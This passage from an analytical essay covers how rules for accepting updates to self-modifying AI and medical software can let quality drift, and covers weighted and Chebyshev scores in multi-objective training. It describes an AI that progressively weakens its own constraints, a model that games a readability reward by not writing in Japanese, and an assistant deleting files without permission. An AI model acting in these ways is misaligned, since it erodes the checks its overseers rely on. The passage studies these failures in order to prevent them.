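Over twenty updates, each endpoint falls ten times by 0.025 and rises ten times by 0.0125, a net loss of 0.125. Among 1,000 people with the disease, the original software missed 100, and the latest version misses 225. Yet every update improved one endpoint, and none used more than half of its allowance. After just two updates, the software is already worse than the original on both endpoints, so the original dominates it, as (5, 5) dominates (4, 4).

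The worst-case loss grows with the number of objectives. Suppose a system has k objectives with the same margin ε, and each change raises one objective very slightly and lowers every other by ε. If each objective rises once, then after k changes every objective has fallen by almost (k − 1)ε. With ten objectives and a margin of one point, ten changes could lower every objective by about nine points.

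### Which version should the candidate be compared with?

Feng and colleagues tested several approval policies with the same margin but different reference versions, meaning the versions with which a candidate is compared. One policy used the latest approved model, another used the original, and a third used every model approved so far. For comparison, they also included a policy of never updating. In the first simulation, the proposals declined in the alternating pattern described above. In the second, they improved for fifteen rounds and then alternately declined and improved, switching every ten rounds. These are the average final scores, with sensitivity first and specificity second:

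| Policy | Declining proposals | Proposals that rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.788, 0.787 | 0.697, 0.697 |
| Compare with the latest | 0.715, 0.719 | 0.801, 0.801 |
| Compare with the original | 0.779, 0.778 | 0.749, 0.749 |
| Compare with every earlier version | 0.778, 0.781 | 0.799, 0.799 |

Comparing each update only with the latest version produced bio-creep. Over 200 rounds, that policy accepted about nine updates on average, and both endpoints fell by about 0.07. It accepted far fewer updates than in the worked example because the simulated procedure required statistical evidence before approving an update. But when proposals rose and fell, the same policy did very well because it rejected the large declines.

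If every candidate is compared with the original system, no score can fall more than one margin below its starting value, however many updates the system accepts. But this policy does not protect later gains. If the software starts at 0.70 on both endpoints and improves to 0.80, a candidate with 0.71 and 0.70 still passes, because it beats the original on one endpoint and matches it on the other. In the second simulation, the policy approved about 42 updates, including many that undid earlier progress.

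Comparing each candidate with every earlier version prevents both kinds of loss. No score can fall more than one margin below the best value any earlier version reached. A candidate must also beat each earlier version on at least one objective, so the system cannot return to an old version or adopt one that an old version dominates.

| Reference version | Lowest an objective can fall | What the rule still permits |
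|---|---|---|
| The latest | No fixed limit | Steady decline on every objective |
| The original | One margin below its original score | Loss of everything gained since the start |
| Every earlier version | One margin below its best score so far | Small losses, provided the candidate beats each earlier version on something |

These limits assume exact scores. With noisy tests, a system that checks many candidates will sometimes approve a bad one by chance. Feng and colleagues' third policy therefore also limits the expected number of bad approvals. In their simulations, the limit was 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds.

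The extra protection delayed good updates. In a simulation where each proposal improved both endpoints by 4%, the software finished at about 0.80 under all the updating policies. But its average score over the whole run was 0.753 under the policy that compared proposals with every earlier version, and 0.770 under the one that compared them only with the latest. For a medical test, that delay would mean some wrong results that faster approval could have avoided.

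The policy also depends on conditions staying fairly constant. When Feng and colleagues made the relative quality of the models change over time, the policy approved updates that were better only temporarily. Its average score was 0.687, compared with 0.711 for never updating.

The best score so far may also be a bad standard. The earlier edit raised the assistant's caution score from 70 to 85 by adding pointless questions. A later edit that removes them and lowers the score to 80 would pass if the margin allows a five-point drop. If the margin allows only one point, the edit would fail against any earlier version that scored 85 but pass against the original. So the original may be the better reference version if people trust it more than they trust the scores.

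### What the FDA now asks for

The FDA has since turned its proposal into guidance, the current version of which is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A manufacturer of a device that uses AI can submit a plan for future changes when it first applies to sell the device. As the law firm Ballard Spahr's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* explains, the manufacturer can then make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each one. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan should describe the planned modifications and the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and assess their impact.

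Requiring the manufacturer to describe its changes in advance leaves less room for bio-creep than the simulations did, where the manufacturer could propose any change. But a list of permitted changes does not prevent losses from accumulating if the manufacturer may retrain the same model many times. Whether losses accumulate depends on the validation method, particularly its margin and its reference version. The FDA (2026) has also published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, seeking comments on how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

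### Measuring drift from the original

Evaluating self-improving AI agents requires a similar choice of reference version. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) chose the original, arguing that comparing each version only with the previous one could hide a slow change that builds up over many cycles.

Sahoo and colleagues ran their system with the language model Qwen3-8B on 189 tasks, 63 each from benchmarks of programming, mathematics and truthfulness. In each of up to 20 cycles, the model answered a task, and the system scored the answer and used the results to write a prompt asking for a better one. The process they describe is closer to revising an answer repeatedly than to making a lasting change to the model, although they call the result of each cycle an improved model.

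After each cycle, the system compared the new answer with the first one and calculated a Goal Drift Index from four measurements:

- Semantic drift has a weight of 0.38. It is the distance between the two answers' embeddings, lists of numbers that a model uses to represent meaning.
- Distributional drift has a weight of 0.29. It compares the embeddings of recent answers as a group with those of the original answers.
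- Structural drift has a weight of 0.21. It covers features such as length, number of lines, lists and blocks of code.
- Lexical drift has a weight of 0.12. It compares how often each word appears.

The system stopped work on a task if the index rose above a threshold, reported as 0.44. It also stopped if the answers had ceased to improve, if an answer satisfied none of a list of explicit constraints, or if recent scores suggested that earlier gains were about to disappear. These are the average results:

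| Tasks | Quality before and after | Drift index |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 → 0.795 | 0.320 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 → 0.805 | 0.330 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 → 0.704 | 0.354 |

The system recorded no constraint violations in programming or mathematics and 170 in truthfulness, more than half of them fabrications. Drift rose during the first few cycles and then levelled off.

Several of the figures in *SAHOO* contradict one another. It gives the share of tasks that converged as 27.5%, 91.5% and 91.0% in different places, but its count of 173 out of 189 matches only 91.5%. It describes the calibration set as six tasks in one place and eighteen in another. It says mathematics had the lowest drift, but its figure for programming is lower. Its reported ratios of quality gained to drift also do not fit its own formula. For truthfulness, the average gain of 0.026 divided by the average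 drift of 0.354 is about 0.07, but the reported ratio is 0.599. An average of many ratios can differ from a ratio of two averages, but a difference this large needs an explanation.

Sahoo and colleagues also did not run the same loop without the safeguards, so the experiment cannot show whether the safeguards made any difference. They expect the loop would have drifted more without them.

A more basic problem is that the index mostly measures changes in text. If a model replaces a wrong solution with a correct one, the words, length and embedding may all change a great deal, and the index will rise even though the model is doing what people wanted. The index can also miss a harmful change. Suppose the assistant used to say "I will ask before I delete the files" and now says "I will delete the files before I ask". The two sentences have the same words and length, so lexical and structural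 drift are both zero. The embeddings would probably differ somewhat, but not nearly enough to reflect the risk that users lose files they wanted to keep.

Sahoo and colleagues fitted the index's weights to experts' judgements of which answers had drifted, so the index has some connection to what people care about. But the calibration set was small, and the fitting could only adjust how much each measurement counted. The list of constraints checks values more directly because it tests for particular failures, such as making things up. For the assistant, a useful check would be to compare how often it and the original delete files without permission.

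### Gandhi and the pill

In all these examples, the margin and the test stay the same while the system changes. But a self-modifying system may also change how it judges further changes. Scott Alexander (2012) illustrates this in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* with a story about Gandhi. Gandhi refuses a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into a murderer, because he does not want anyone to die. He then accepts the same amount to take a pill that would reduce his reluctance to murder by only 1%, because he would still be a pacifist and could give the money to charity.

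The offer is then repeated. The original Gandhi might be willing to take five pills and stop at 95%, the lowest level at which he is sure he would keep to his ideals. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill has only 95% of the original reluctance. He cares a little less about pacifism and thinks 90% would be fine. At 90%, he feels the same about 85%. If he continues like this, he ends up a murderer, the outcome he refused at the start.

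This is value drift, a cumulative change in what a system effectively pursues, which nobody intended at any step. *Twenty small updates* would have produced a similar decline in Gandhi's pacifism, but his case is harder to fix. In Feng and colleagues' simulations, someone could stop the decline by comparing each candidate with the original. With Gandhi, the later version of him chooses the comparison, and he no longer agrees with the original about how much loss is acceptable.

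*Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification* (2018) describes an AI that can weaken one of its own constraints to perform better. The first version is confident that it will still obey the constraint at 95% of its original strength, so it weakens it to that level. The next version weakens it to 95% of the new strength, which is 90.25% of the original. If every version does the same, the constraint falls below half its original strength after fourteen changes. Limiting the size of each change would not prevent this, because even small changes can make later versions more willing to go further.

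Alexander's solution is for Gandhi to commit in advance, by swearing an oath, to take only five pills. If he did not trust himself to keep the oath, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who would destroy them if he took a sixth. The boundary at 95% is somewhat arbitrary, but it works if every later Gandhi expects it to hold. Alexander calls such a boundary a Schelling fence, after the Schelling point, an option that people settle on because it stands out.

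Gandhi's plan is stronger than a private resolution because his later selves do not control the friend. The equivalent for the assistant is to keep the original's scores, the margin and the acceptance test where it cannot edit them, and to let the engineers run the test. If the assistant could rewrite any of these, a slightly less cautious version could choose a slightly weaker test.

A fixed commitment can also preserve a mistake. One commenter on the 2018 essay argues that a value may change because it conflicted with other values, and that the original value may have been wrong. A system that could never move its boundary could not correct such an error. The engineers can allow for corrections by periodically reviewing the boundary themselves. Feng and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for medical software, in which updates are approved automatically and human experts conduct a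 thorough review every couple of years.

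## What does a single combined score decide, and what does it hide?

None of the rules so far weighs what a change gains against what it loses. Scalarization does this by combining several objectives into one number. Its most common form is the weighted sum. If fᵢ(x) is version x's score on objective i, and wᵢ is that objective's weight, the combined score is:

S(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₖfₖ(x)

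Every weight is positive, and the weights add up to 1. A candidate replaces the incumbent if its combined score is higher. These are the combined scores of the assistant's five versions under three choices of weights:

| Version | Task success, truthfulness, caution | Equal weights | Task success counts double | Caution counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 60, 80, 70 | 70.0 | 67.5 | 70.0 |
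| A | 64, 83, 70 | 72.3 | 70.3 | 71.8 |
| B | 57, 80, 68 | 68.3 | 65.5 | 68.3 |
| C | 72, 80, 58 | 70.0 | 70.5 | 67.0 |
| D | 75, 79, 70 | 74.7 | 74.8 | 73.5 |

The ratio of two objectives' weights determines how many points gained on one make up for a point lost on the other. If caution has twice the weight of task success, a gain of two points in task success makes up for a loss of one point in caution. Candidate C loses twelve points in caution and gains twelve in task success, so it passes only if task success has the greater weight. Candidate D loses one point in truthfulness and gains fifteen in task success, so it fails only if truthfulness has at least fifteen times the weight of task success. Engineers who disagree about the weights can therefore still agree to accept D.

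In *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), the combined reward for training search agents is the quality of the agent's answer, from 0 to 1, plus 0.25 times its progress in finding relevant documents, also from 0 to 1. The researchers chose 0.25 so that a fully correct answer would always outrank a completely wrong one. When the difference in quality is smaller, the worse answer can still score higher. An answer of quality 0.6 with full progress earns 0.85, while an answer of quality 0.8 with no progress earns 0.80.

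A weighted sum gives each version a single score, so any two versions are either ranked or tied. It also prevents the cycles that can occur when a system accepts any version that the current one does not dominate. Each accepted change raises the combined score, and a dominated version always scores lower than the version that dominates it. So as long as the weights stay fixed and the scores are accurate, no earlier version can dominate the current one.

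### Losses inside a rising total

A rule that accepts any update that raises the combined score sets no limit on how far a single objective can fall. In Feng and colleagues' example of medical software, half of the proposed updates lowered sensitivity by 0.025 and raised specificity by 0.0125. If specificity has three times the weight of sensitivity, each of these updates raises the combined score. Starting from 0.90 on both, eight of them would take specificity to 1.00 and sensitivity to 0.70. The combined score would rise from 0.900 to 0.925, and missed cases per 1,000 people with the disease from 100 to 300.

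Someone who had deliberately chosen those weights might accept this result. But people often choose weights with small changes in mind, and a weighted sum applies the same rate however little of an objective is left. A rate that seems fair for the first two points lost may seem terrible for the twentieth.

The units also matter. If the engineers start scoring caution out of 10 instead of out of 100 and keep its weight the same, caution will have a tenth of its previous influence.

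### Why a balanced version can lose under every choice of weights

Suppose three versions are available, with scores on two objectives:

- A scores (0, 10).
- B scores (10, 0).
- C scores (4, 4).

These three versions are separate from the assistant's candidates. None of them dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. If the first objective has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, A scores 10(1 − w), B scores 10w and C always scores 4. The scores of A and B add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more. C therefore never has the highest score, whatever the weights, and a system that starts at C will move to A or B.

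Each version can be plotted as a point, with its first score on the horizontal axis and its second on the vertical axis. Points with the same combined score lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. As the line moves up and to the right, the last point it touches is the best version. Whatever the weights, the line passes C before it has passed both A and B, so C is never the best version.

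If the set of available scores is convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two of its points lies inside the set, then every Pareto-optimal point p has the highest weighted score, possibly tied, for some choice of weights. With two objectives, the points that beat p on both form a second convex region, which does not overlap the set. A straight line through p can therefore separate the two regions, and its slope gives the weights, one of which may have to be zero. With more than two objectives, the line becomes a plane or hyperplane, and the result is known as the supporting hyperplane theorem.

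*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) uses this argument to explain why training a language model with fixed weights can miss parts of the front. For a finite list of versions, a weighted sum can select only those that a rubber band stretched around all the points would touch. C lies below the line from A to B, so the band doesn't touch it. If C scored (6, 6) instead, it would lie above that line and would win whenever w was between 0.4 and 0.6.

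Even when the set is convex, a weighted sum may not select a balanced point. If the front is a straight line from (0, 10) to (10, 0), equal weights give every point the same score, and any other weights select one of the two endpoints.

Rejecting C is reasonable if only average scores matter. If the company used A for half of its requests and B for the other half, the averages would be (5, 5), which beats C's (4, 4) on both objectives. Allowing such mixtures fills in the gap and makes the set convex. But if the second objective is caution, half of the requests would go to an assistant with no caution, and a better average would not help the users whose files it deleted.

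### Judging a version by its worst shortfall

The Chebyshev score, also spelled Tchebycheff, can select C. It starts from an ideal point z, which lists the best score one hopes for on each objective. It then measures how far a version falls short of the ideal on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and keeps only the largest:

T(x) = the largest of wᵢ(zᵢ − fᵢ(x)) over all objectives i

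A candidate replaces the incumbent if its worst weighted shortfall is smaller. With an ideal of (10, 10) and both weights set to 1, A and B each have a worst shortfall of 10 and C has one of 6, so C wins. If the weights are w and 1 − w, C wins whenever w is between 0.375 and 0.625.

*Diffusion Tree Sampling for Inference Time Adaptation of Crystal Generative Models* (2026) presents the two scores as opposite ends of one family. A score in this family is the pth root of the sum of the weighted shortfalls, each raised to the power p. At p = 1, it ranks versions exactly as the weighted sum does. As p increases, the largest shortfall matters more, and at infinity only the largest counts. Lower scores are better, so with every weight set to 1, A beats C at p = 1 (10 to 12), but C beats A at p = 2 (about 8.5 to 10).

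According to *GaussianPSL* (2025), every Pareto-optimal version minimizes the Chebyshev score for some choice of weights, although nobody knows in advance which weights will select which version. Even so, a learning agent can fail to find some of these versions. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested agents with eleven settings of the weights. Agents using a weighted sum struggled to find solutions in the non-convex parts of the front, while agents using a Chebyshev score found several of them but still missed part of the front.

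The choice of ideal point can decide whether a change passes. Suppose the assistant's engineers give all three objectives a weight of 1 and set the ideal for each to the best score among the five versions, which gives (75, 83, 70). The incumbent's worst shortfall is then 15 points, on task success, and candidate C's is 12, on caution, so C passes. If they instead set each ideal to a perfect 100, the incumbent's worst shortfall is 40 and C's is 42, so C fails. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) reports that the true ideal is not readily available in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, and uses a moving estimate instead. As the estimate moves, the ranking of two unchanged versions can reverse.

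The Chebyshev score also depends only on the worst shortfall. With an ideal of (10, 10), a change from (4, 9) to (5, 5) passes because it reduces the worst shortfall from 6 to 5, even though it gains one point on the first objective and loses four on the second. A change from (4, 4) to (4, 9) leaves the score at 6, so a rule that requires a lower score rejects a Pareto improvement. The augmented Chebyshev score fixes this second problem by adding a small weighted sum to the Chebyshev score.

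Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026) report in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* that scoring a system by its worst objective often makes deep reinforcement learning unstable. A smoothed version of the score shifts gradually, rather than abruptly, when a different objective becomes the worst. Their method for training robots moves towards the unsmoothed score when similar changes to the system would improve each objective, and back towards the smoothed one when the objectives conflict.

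### Is one number enough?

The choice of a combining rule is part of a wider dispute about whether a single number can express what an intelligent system should pursue. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that all the abilities we associate with intelligence can arise from maximizing one reward in a rich environment. For example, a squirrel that minimizes hunger has to recognize nuts, remember where it buried them and keep other squirrels from stealing them. The paper also states that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives.

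Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that one reward may be sufficient for abilities such as learning and imitation, but make several objections to relying on it:

- No linear weighting favours a version in a dented part of the Pareto front, such as C in the example with A and B.
- A single number cannot represent some preferences, such as one that always puts the first objective ahead of the second, however small the difference.
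- A system that has learned only from the combined reward has little to go on if people later change their priorities, while one that has learned about each objective can adapt quickly.
- If something goes wrong, the system can report only that it maximized its reward. Separate scores can show which trade-off it made and what would have happened under another.

The Pareto front objection applies to weighted sums but not to every single-number score, since a Chebyshev score can select C. The strict priority objection applies when scores can take any value. If scores are whole points from 0 to 100, the engineers could put caution ahead of task success by using 101 × caution + task success, because one point of caution then outweighs the whole range of task success. The other two objections are stronger because they apply to any combined score. A combined score discards information that people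 may need later. For example, a version with 80 on truthfulness and 60 on caution has the same equally weighted score as one with 60 and 80.

In standard reinforcement learning, a system receives a reward at each step that depends only on the current situation and action, and it tries to maximize the expected total, usually with later rewards discounted. When there are several such rewards, a rule for combining them can rank every possible policy, or way of behaving. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a single reward can reproduce this ranking only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. Except in trivial cases, no single reward can reproduce a rule that judges policies by their worst objective, counts how many targets they meet, or maximizes one objective once another has reached a minimum.

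A coin toss shows why no single reward can reproduce the worst-objective rule. One policy earns 10 on the first objective and 0 on the second, another earns 0 and 10, and a third tosses a coin at the start to decide which of the two to follow. The third earns 5 on each objective on average, so the rule ranks it above the other two, which each earn 0 on their worst objective. But under any single reward, the third policy's expected total is the average of the other two totals, so it can't be higher than both.

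Silver and colleagues could reply that a suitable reward can induce any behaviour. Skalse and Abate agree that a single reward can make almost any policy the best one. But they require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because real systems rarely find the best one. An acceptance rule must also rank imperfect options correctly, since the incumbent and the candidate are usually both imperfect.

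However, the theorem restricts rewards given step by step, and an acceptance test doesn't have to score a system that way. The engineers can test a complete version, record its average on each objective and apply any rule to the results, including a Chebyshev score or a minimum level of caution. So the test may let them enforce a requirement that they could not express as a training reward.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding

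The strongest argument for a weighted sum comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who proved in 1955 that a few plausible assumptions about choice under uncertainty require one. He was concerned with how to combine the interests of different people. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, set out the premises:

- Each person's evaluation of uncertain prospects follows expected utility theory. This means that the value of a prospect is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.
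- The overall moral evaluation follows expected utility theory too.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The conclusion is that overall value equals a weighted sum of the individual utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the proof with an example in which Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so each person's utility is 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut. Ann's utility for an apple is *a*, and Bob's for a strawberry is *s*. Overall value is 0 if both get coconuts and 1 if both get bananas.

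1. Compare two prospects. Under the first, there is a 50% chance that Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry, and otherwise both get coconuts. Under the second, a coin toss decides which of them gets their fruit, and the other gets a coconut.
2. Ann has an even chance of an apple under both prospects, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry. The prospects are equally good for each of them, so they are equally good overall.
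3. Since overall value follows expected utility theory, the value of giving both people their fruit equals the value of giving it only to Ann plus the value of giving it only to Bob.
4. If Bob has a coconut either way, the overall evaluation depends only on Ann's. The value of giving only Ann her fruit is therefore some weight w times a. Similarly, the value of giving only Bob his is some weight v times s.
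5. The value of giving both people their fruit is therefore wa + vs.

Applying the theorem to a self-modifying system would mean replacing Ann and Bob with objectives, which makes the third premise much less plausible. Suppose one update has an even chance of making the assistant both capable and cautious, and otherwise makes it neither. Another has an even chance of making it capable but reckless, and otherwise makes it cautious but incapable. Each objective has the same chances under both updates, so the premise implies that the updates are equally good. But many people would prefer the first, because a capable, reckless assistant can do far more damage than an incapable one. Adding scores works best when the value of doing well on one objective does not depend on how well the system does on another.

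Even where the premises hold, they support adding utilities rather than benchmark scores. Amartya Sen similarly objected that the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem need not measure how well off people are. Suppose the utility of each objective is the square root of its score, so that each extra point matters less than the one before. With equal weights, the version that scores (4, 4) has a total utility of 2 + 2 = 4, and the version that scores (0, 10) has about 3.2, so the balanced version now wins. The earlier failure came partly from adding raw scores, and developers can avoid it if they know how the value of a point changes along the scale.

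The theorem also doesn't determine the weights, and it assumes that every pair of prospects can be ranked. In *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon drop that assumption and obtain a set of weighted sums instead of one. If the engineers accepted a change only when every weighting in their set favoured it, some trade-offs would again have no ranking. With the three weightings in the assistant's table, they would accept A and D, reject B and have no verdict on C.

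### Combined scores in language model training

Developers often train language models on a weighted sum of rewards. This combined reward determines which behaviour becomes more common, although no separate test accepts or rejects each training step. Recent experiments show that the stated weights can be a poor guide to what a model learns.

Part of the problem comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular training algorithm. The model writes several answers to a question, and the algorithm adds up the rewards for each answer. It then subtracts the group's average and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the totals are. The result determines how strongly training reinforces each answer. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards, where one answer fails both tests. The results are −0.71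 and 0.71 whether the other answer passes one test or both, so passing the second test earns no extra reinforcement.

*BalCapRL* (2026) proves that GRPO also treats any two answers with the same weighted total alike, whichever rewards they earned. *Decomposer* (2026) adds that a reward that varies widely can dominate the total even when other rewards have substantial weights. Liu and colleagues' solution is to adjust each reward separately before adding them. A small model they trained this way to use software tools averaged 32.8% accuracy, compared with 30.2% under GRPO, and formatted 80.7% of its answers correctly, compared with 76.3%.

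They also trained models to solve mathematics problems in no more than 4,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Keeping answers short was much easier than getting them right, so the models learned it first, and correctness fell early in training. For DeepSeek-R1-7B, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 barely changed the share of answers over the limit. A clear increase came only at 0.25. Liu and colleagues then gave the length reward only to correct answers. These are the results for their method on AIME, a set of competition problems:

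| Version of DeepSeek-R1-7B | Correct answers | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Separate rewards for correctness and length | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Length reward only for correct answers | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Training produced a trade-off when correctness and brevity were rewarded separately, but a Pareto improvement on the original model when the reward was conditional. Simply adding the two objectives was a mistake because the value of brevity depends on correctness, and a short wrong answer is of little use.

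Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, tested nine ways of combining objectives, including a weighted sum and a smoothed Chebyshev score, plus a method of their own. They used each method to train three small models to give correct, concise and clear answers to MATH-500 mathematics problems. In 19 of the 30 runs, accuracy fell substantially from its peak while another objective improved. Eighteen of those 19 runs used Qwen2.5 models. On Qwen3-1.7B, only the weighted sum caused such a fall, so the outcome depended heavily on the model as well as the method.

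When Lu and Jiang trained one of the Qwen2.5 models on a weighted sum, its final accuracy was 0.359, compared with 0.535 when they trained for accuracy alone. With the weighted sum, accuracy and clarity still ended well above their starting levels. The trained model was nevertheless a trade-off compared with the original, because conciseness fell slightly, from its maximum of 1 to about 0.96.

Lu and Jiang derive a rule for when a small training step will harm an objective. The change in the objective's average reward is close to the step size multiplied by the covariance between that reward and the combined score. The step therefore harms the objective when the covariance is negative, meaning that answers with higher combined scores tend to earn less of that reward. Suppose a model gives two kinds of answer to a question. Long answers score 1 for accuracy, 0.2 for conciseness and 0.3 for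 clarity, for an equally weighted total of 1.5. Short answers score 0, 1 and 1, for a total of 2. Each step makes the short, wrong answers more common, so the combined score rises as accuracy falls.

The rule applies to one step at a time, and it did not explain every decline. The worst decline came when Lu and Jiang trained a model to summarize news articles. Its summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and their coverage of the articles' content fell from 0.241 to 0.054. Their faithfulness score rose, perhaps because a four-token summary has little room for a false statement.

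## How can a combined score drift as the system changes?

If the scores are accurate and the weights and scales stay fixed, a system that accepts only changes that raise its weighted sum can never see that sum fall. This rules out the cycles and the declines on every objective that looser rules allow.

The requirement that scores be accurate is a serious one. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the measured score rises every time while the true score falls. Suppose a test gives an agent ten tasks and counts a task as solved only if the agent finishes within a time limit. The original agent solves all ten too slowly, so it scores 0. Each update makes the agent fast enough on one task but unable to solve another. After five updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the agent can solve at any speed has fallen from 10 to 5. Moser and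 colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the test with a longer time limit, which would expose the loss.

Even with accurate scores, a system can change in ways nobody intended. The mix of scores can change while the total rises, the scale can change, a new signal can reduce the influence of an old one, or the system can edit the weights.

### The total rises while the mix changes

Suppose an assistant scores 50 on task success and 80 on caution, and each update raises task success by three points and lowers caution by two. If both objectives count equally, every update raises the total by one. After ten updates, the assistant scores 80 on task success and 60 on caution. The total has risen from 130 to 140, although the caution score has fallen by a quarter.

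The rule has served the engineers well if they would still make that exchange when caution is down to 60. But their weights may be right only near the starting point. Suppose they value the two objectives equally while caution is above 70, but think each point of caution below 70 is worth two points of task success:

| Updates | Task success, caution | Total with equal weights | Value to the engineers, compared with the start |
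|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50, 80 | 130 | 0 |
| 5 | 65, 70 | 135 | +5 |
| 10 | 80, 60 | 140 | 0 |
| 15 | 95, 50 | 145 | −5 |

The total rose at the same rate throughout, even though the equal weights were right only for the first five updates.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, found changes of this kind in real training. They trained three small language models to translate English into readable Japanese, using GRPO and the sum of two rewards, one for accuracy and one for readability. A separate language model then compared the translations with those of the untrained model:

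| Model | Accuracy | Readability | Sum | How often the judge preferred the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | 0.66 → 0.62 | 0.70 → 0.86 | 1.36 → 1.48 | 66.0% |
| Qwen | 0.67 → 0.65 | 0.66 → 0.74 | 1.33 → 1.39 | 53.0% |
| Llama | 0.65 → 0.60 | 0.67 → 0.90 | 1.32 → 1.50 | 35.6% |

All three sums rose while accuracy fell. For Sarashina, the judge rated the exchange worthwhile. For Llama, which had the largest rise in the sum, the judge usually preferred the original. The readability reward penalized difficult Japanese words, and Llama eventually learned to avoid them by not writing in Japanese. One of its translations was an English sentence that scored 0.99 for readability.

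### The scale moves

A weighted sum also stops protecting the system if the units change from one comparison to the next. This can happen when a rule scores each candidate by its percentage gain over the incumbent, which may seem a sensible way to combine objectives with different units. Suppose the rule adds up the percentage changes on two objectives and accepts any candidate with a positive result:

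| Change | First objective | Second objective | Sum of percentage changes | Sum of the scores themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) → (16, 5) | +60% | −50% | +10% | 20 → 21 |
| (16, 5) → (9, 8) | −44% | +60% | +16% | 21 → 17 |
| (9, 8) → (10, 10) | +11% | +25% | +36% | 17 → 20 |

After two accepted changes, the system scores (9, 8), which is worse than the start on both objectives. The second change would have failed under a fixed sum. If someone then proposes the original version, it passes too, and the system is back where it started with recorded gains of about 62 percentage points.

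This happens because the value of a point on each objective depends on the incumbent's scores. At (10, 10), a point is worth 10% on either objective. At (16, 5), a point is worth only about 6% on the first objective but 20% on the second. So the system gave up five points on the second objective to gain six on the first, then gave up seven on the first to regain three on the second.

Statisticians who measure inflation face the same problem. *Is the Carli index flawed?* (Levell, 2014) gives an example in which two shops charge 1.00 and 1.25 for a product, swap prices, and later swap back. In each swap, one price rises by 25% and the other falls by 20%, for an average rise of 2.5%. The Carli index, which chains these averages, shows inflation of 5.06%, even though both prices end where they started. In 2013, the UK's Office for National Statistics began publishing a version of its retail price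 index that replaced this average with a geometric mean, which multiplies the ratios instead of adding them. In Levell's example, the geometric mean correctly shows no change.

Levell also cites a proof that a chain of step-by-step comparisons always agrees with a direct comparison of its two ends only if every step has the form f(later)/f(earlier), with the same function f throughout. An acceptance rule can therefore use ratios safely if it multiplies them, because this amounts to comparing the products of the scores. In the table, the product falls from 100 to 80 at the first change, so the rule would stop there. But a product still sets an exchange rate between objectives, since it treats doubling one score as making up for halving another. It also gives zero to any version that scores zero on one objective.

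In some training methods, the scale changes less obviously. Ichihara and colleagues derive a formula showing that a reward's influence under GRPO depends on how much it varies between answers. If two unrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the training signal are about 0.20 and 0.98, so the model learns almost entirely from the second. In the translation experiments, readability varied more than accuracy. A large reward can also affect how strongly training responds to the others. *CorrGRPO* (2026) gives an example in which one of three rewards supplies about 91% of the variance that GRPO uses to scale its updates.

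Ichihara and colleagues use much the same remedy as Liu and colleagues, dividing each reward by its own standard deviation before adding. This raised Llama's accuracy to 0.66 and its readability to 0.69, and the judge preferred it to the original 68.8% of the time. But the method recalculates the standard deviations for each group of answers, so the relative weight of a point on each objective changes as the model does. If readability varies four times as much as accuracy, a point of accuracy counts as much as four of readability. If the two later vary equally, a point of each counts the same. That may be good for training, where the aim is to keep learning about both objectives, but it would make a poor acceptance rule.

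### Rank reversal

Decision analysts have argued since 1983 about a related problem called rank reversal, in which adding or removing one option changes the order of the others. The argument began with the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), a widely used method for choosing between options on several criteria. In its usual form, the AHP gives each option a share of every criterion, with the shares for each criterion adding up to 1, and then takes a weighted sum of each option's shares.

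Wedley and Wijnmalen (2004), in *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals*, work through an example with five criteria. Here X and Y are the original options, and Z is one that someone adds later:

| Criterion | Weight | Shares of X, Y | Shares of X, Y, Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.330 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.110 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.72, 0.18, 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.110 | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.12, 0.18, 0.70 |
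| 4 | 0.225 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.10, 0.40, 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.225 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.54, 0.36, 0.10 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.477, 0.523 | 0.346, 0.321, 0.333 |

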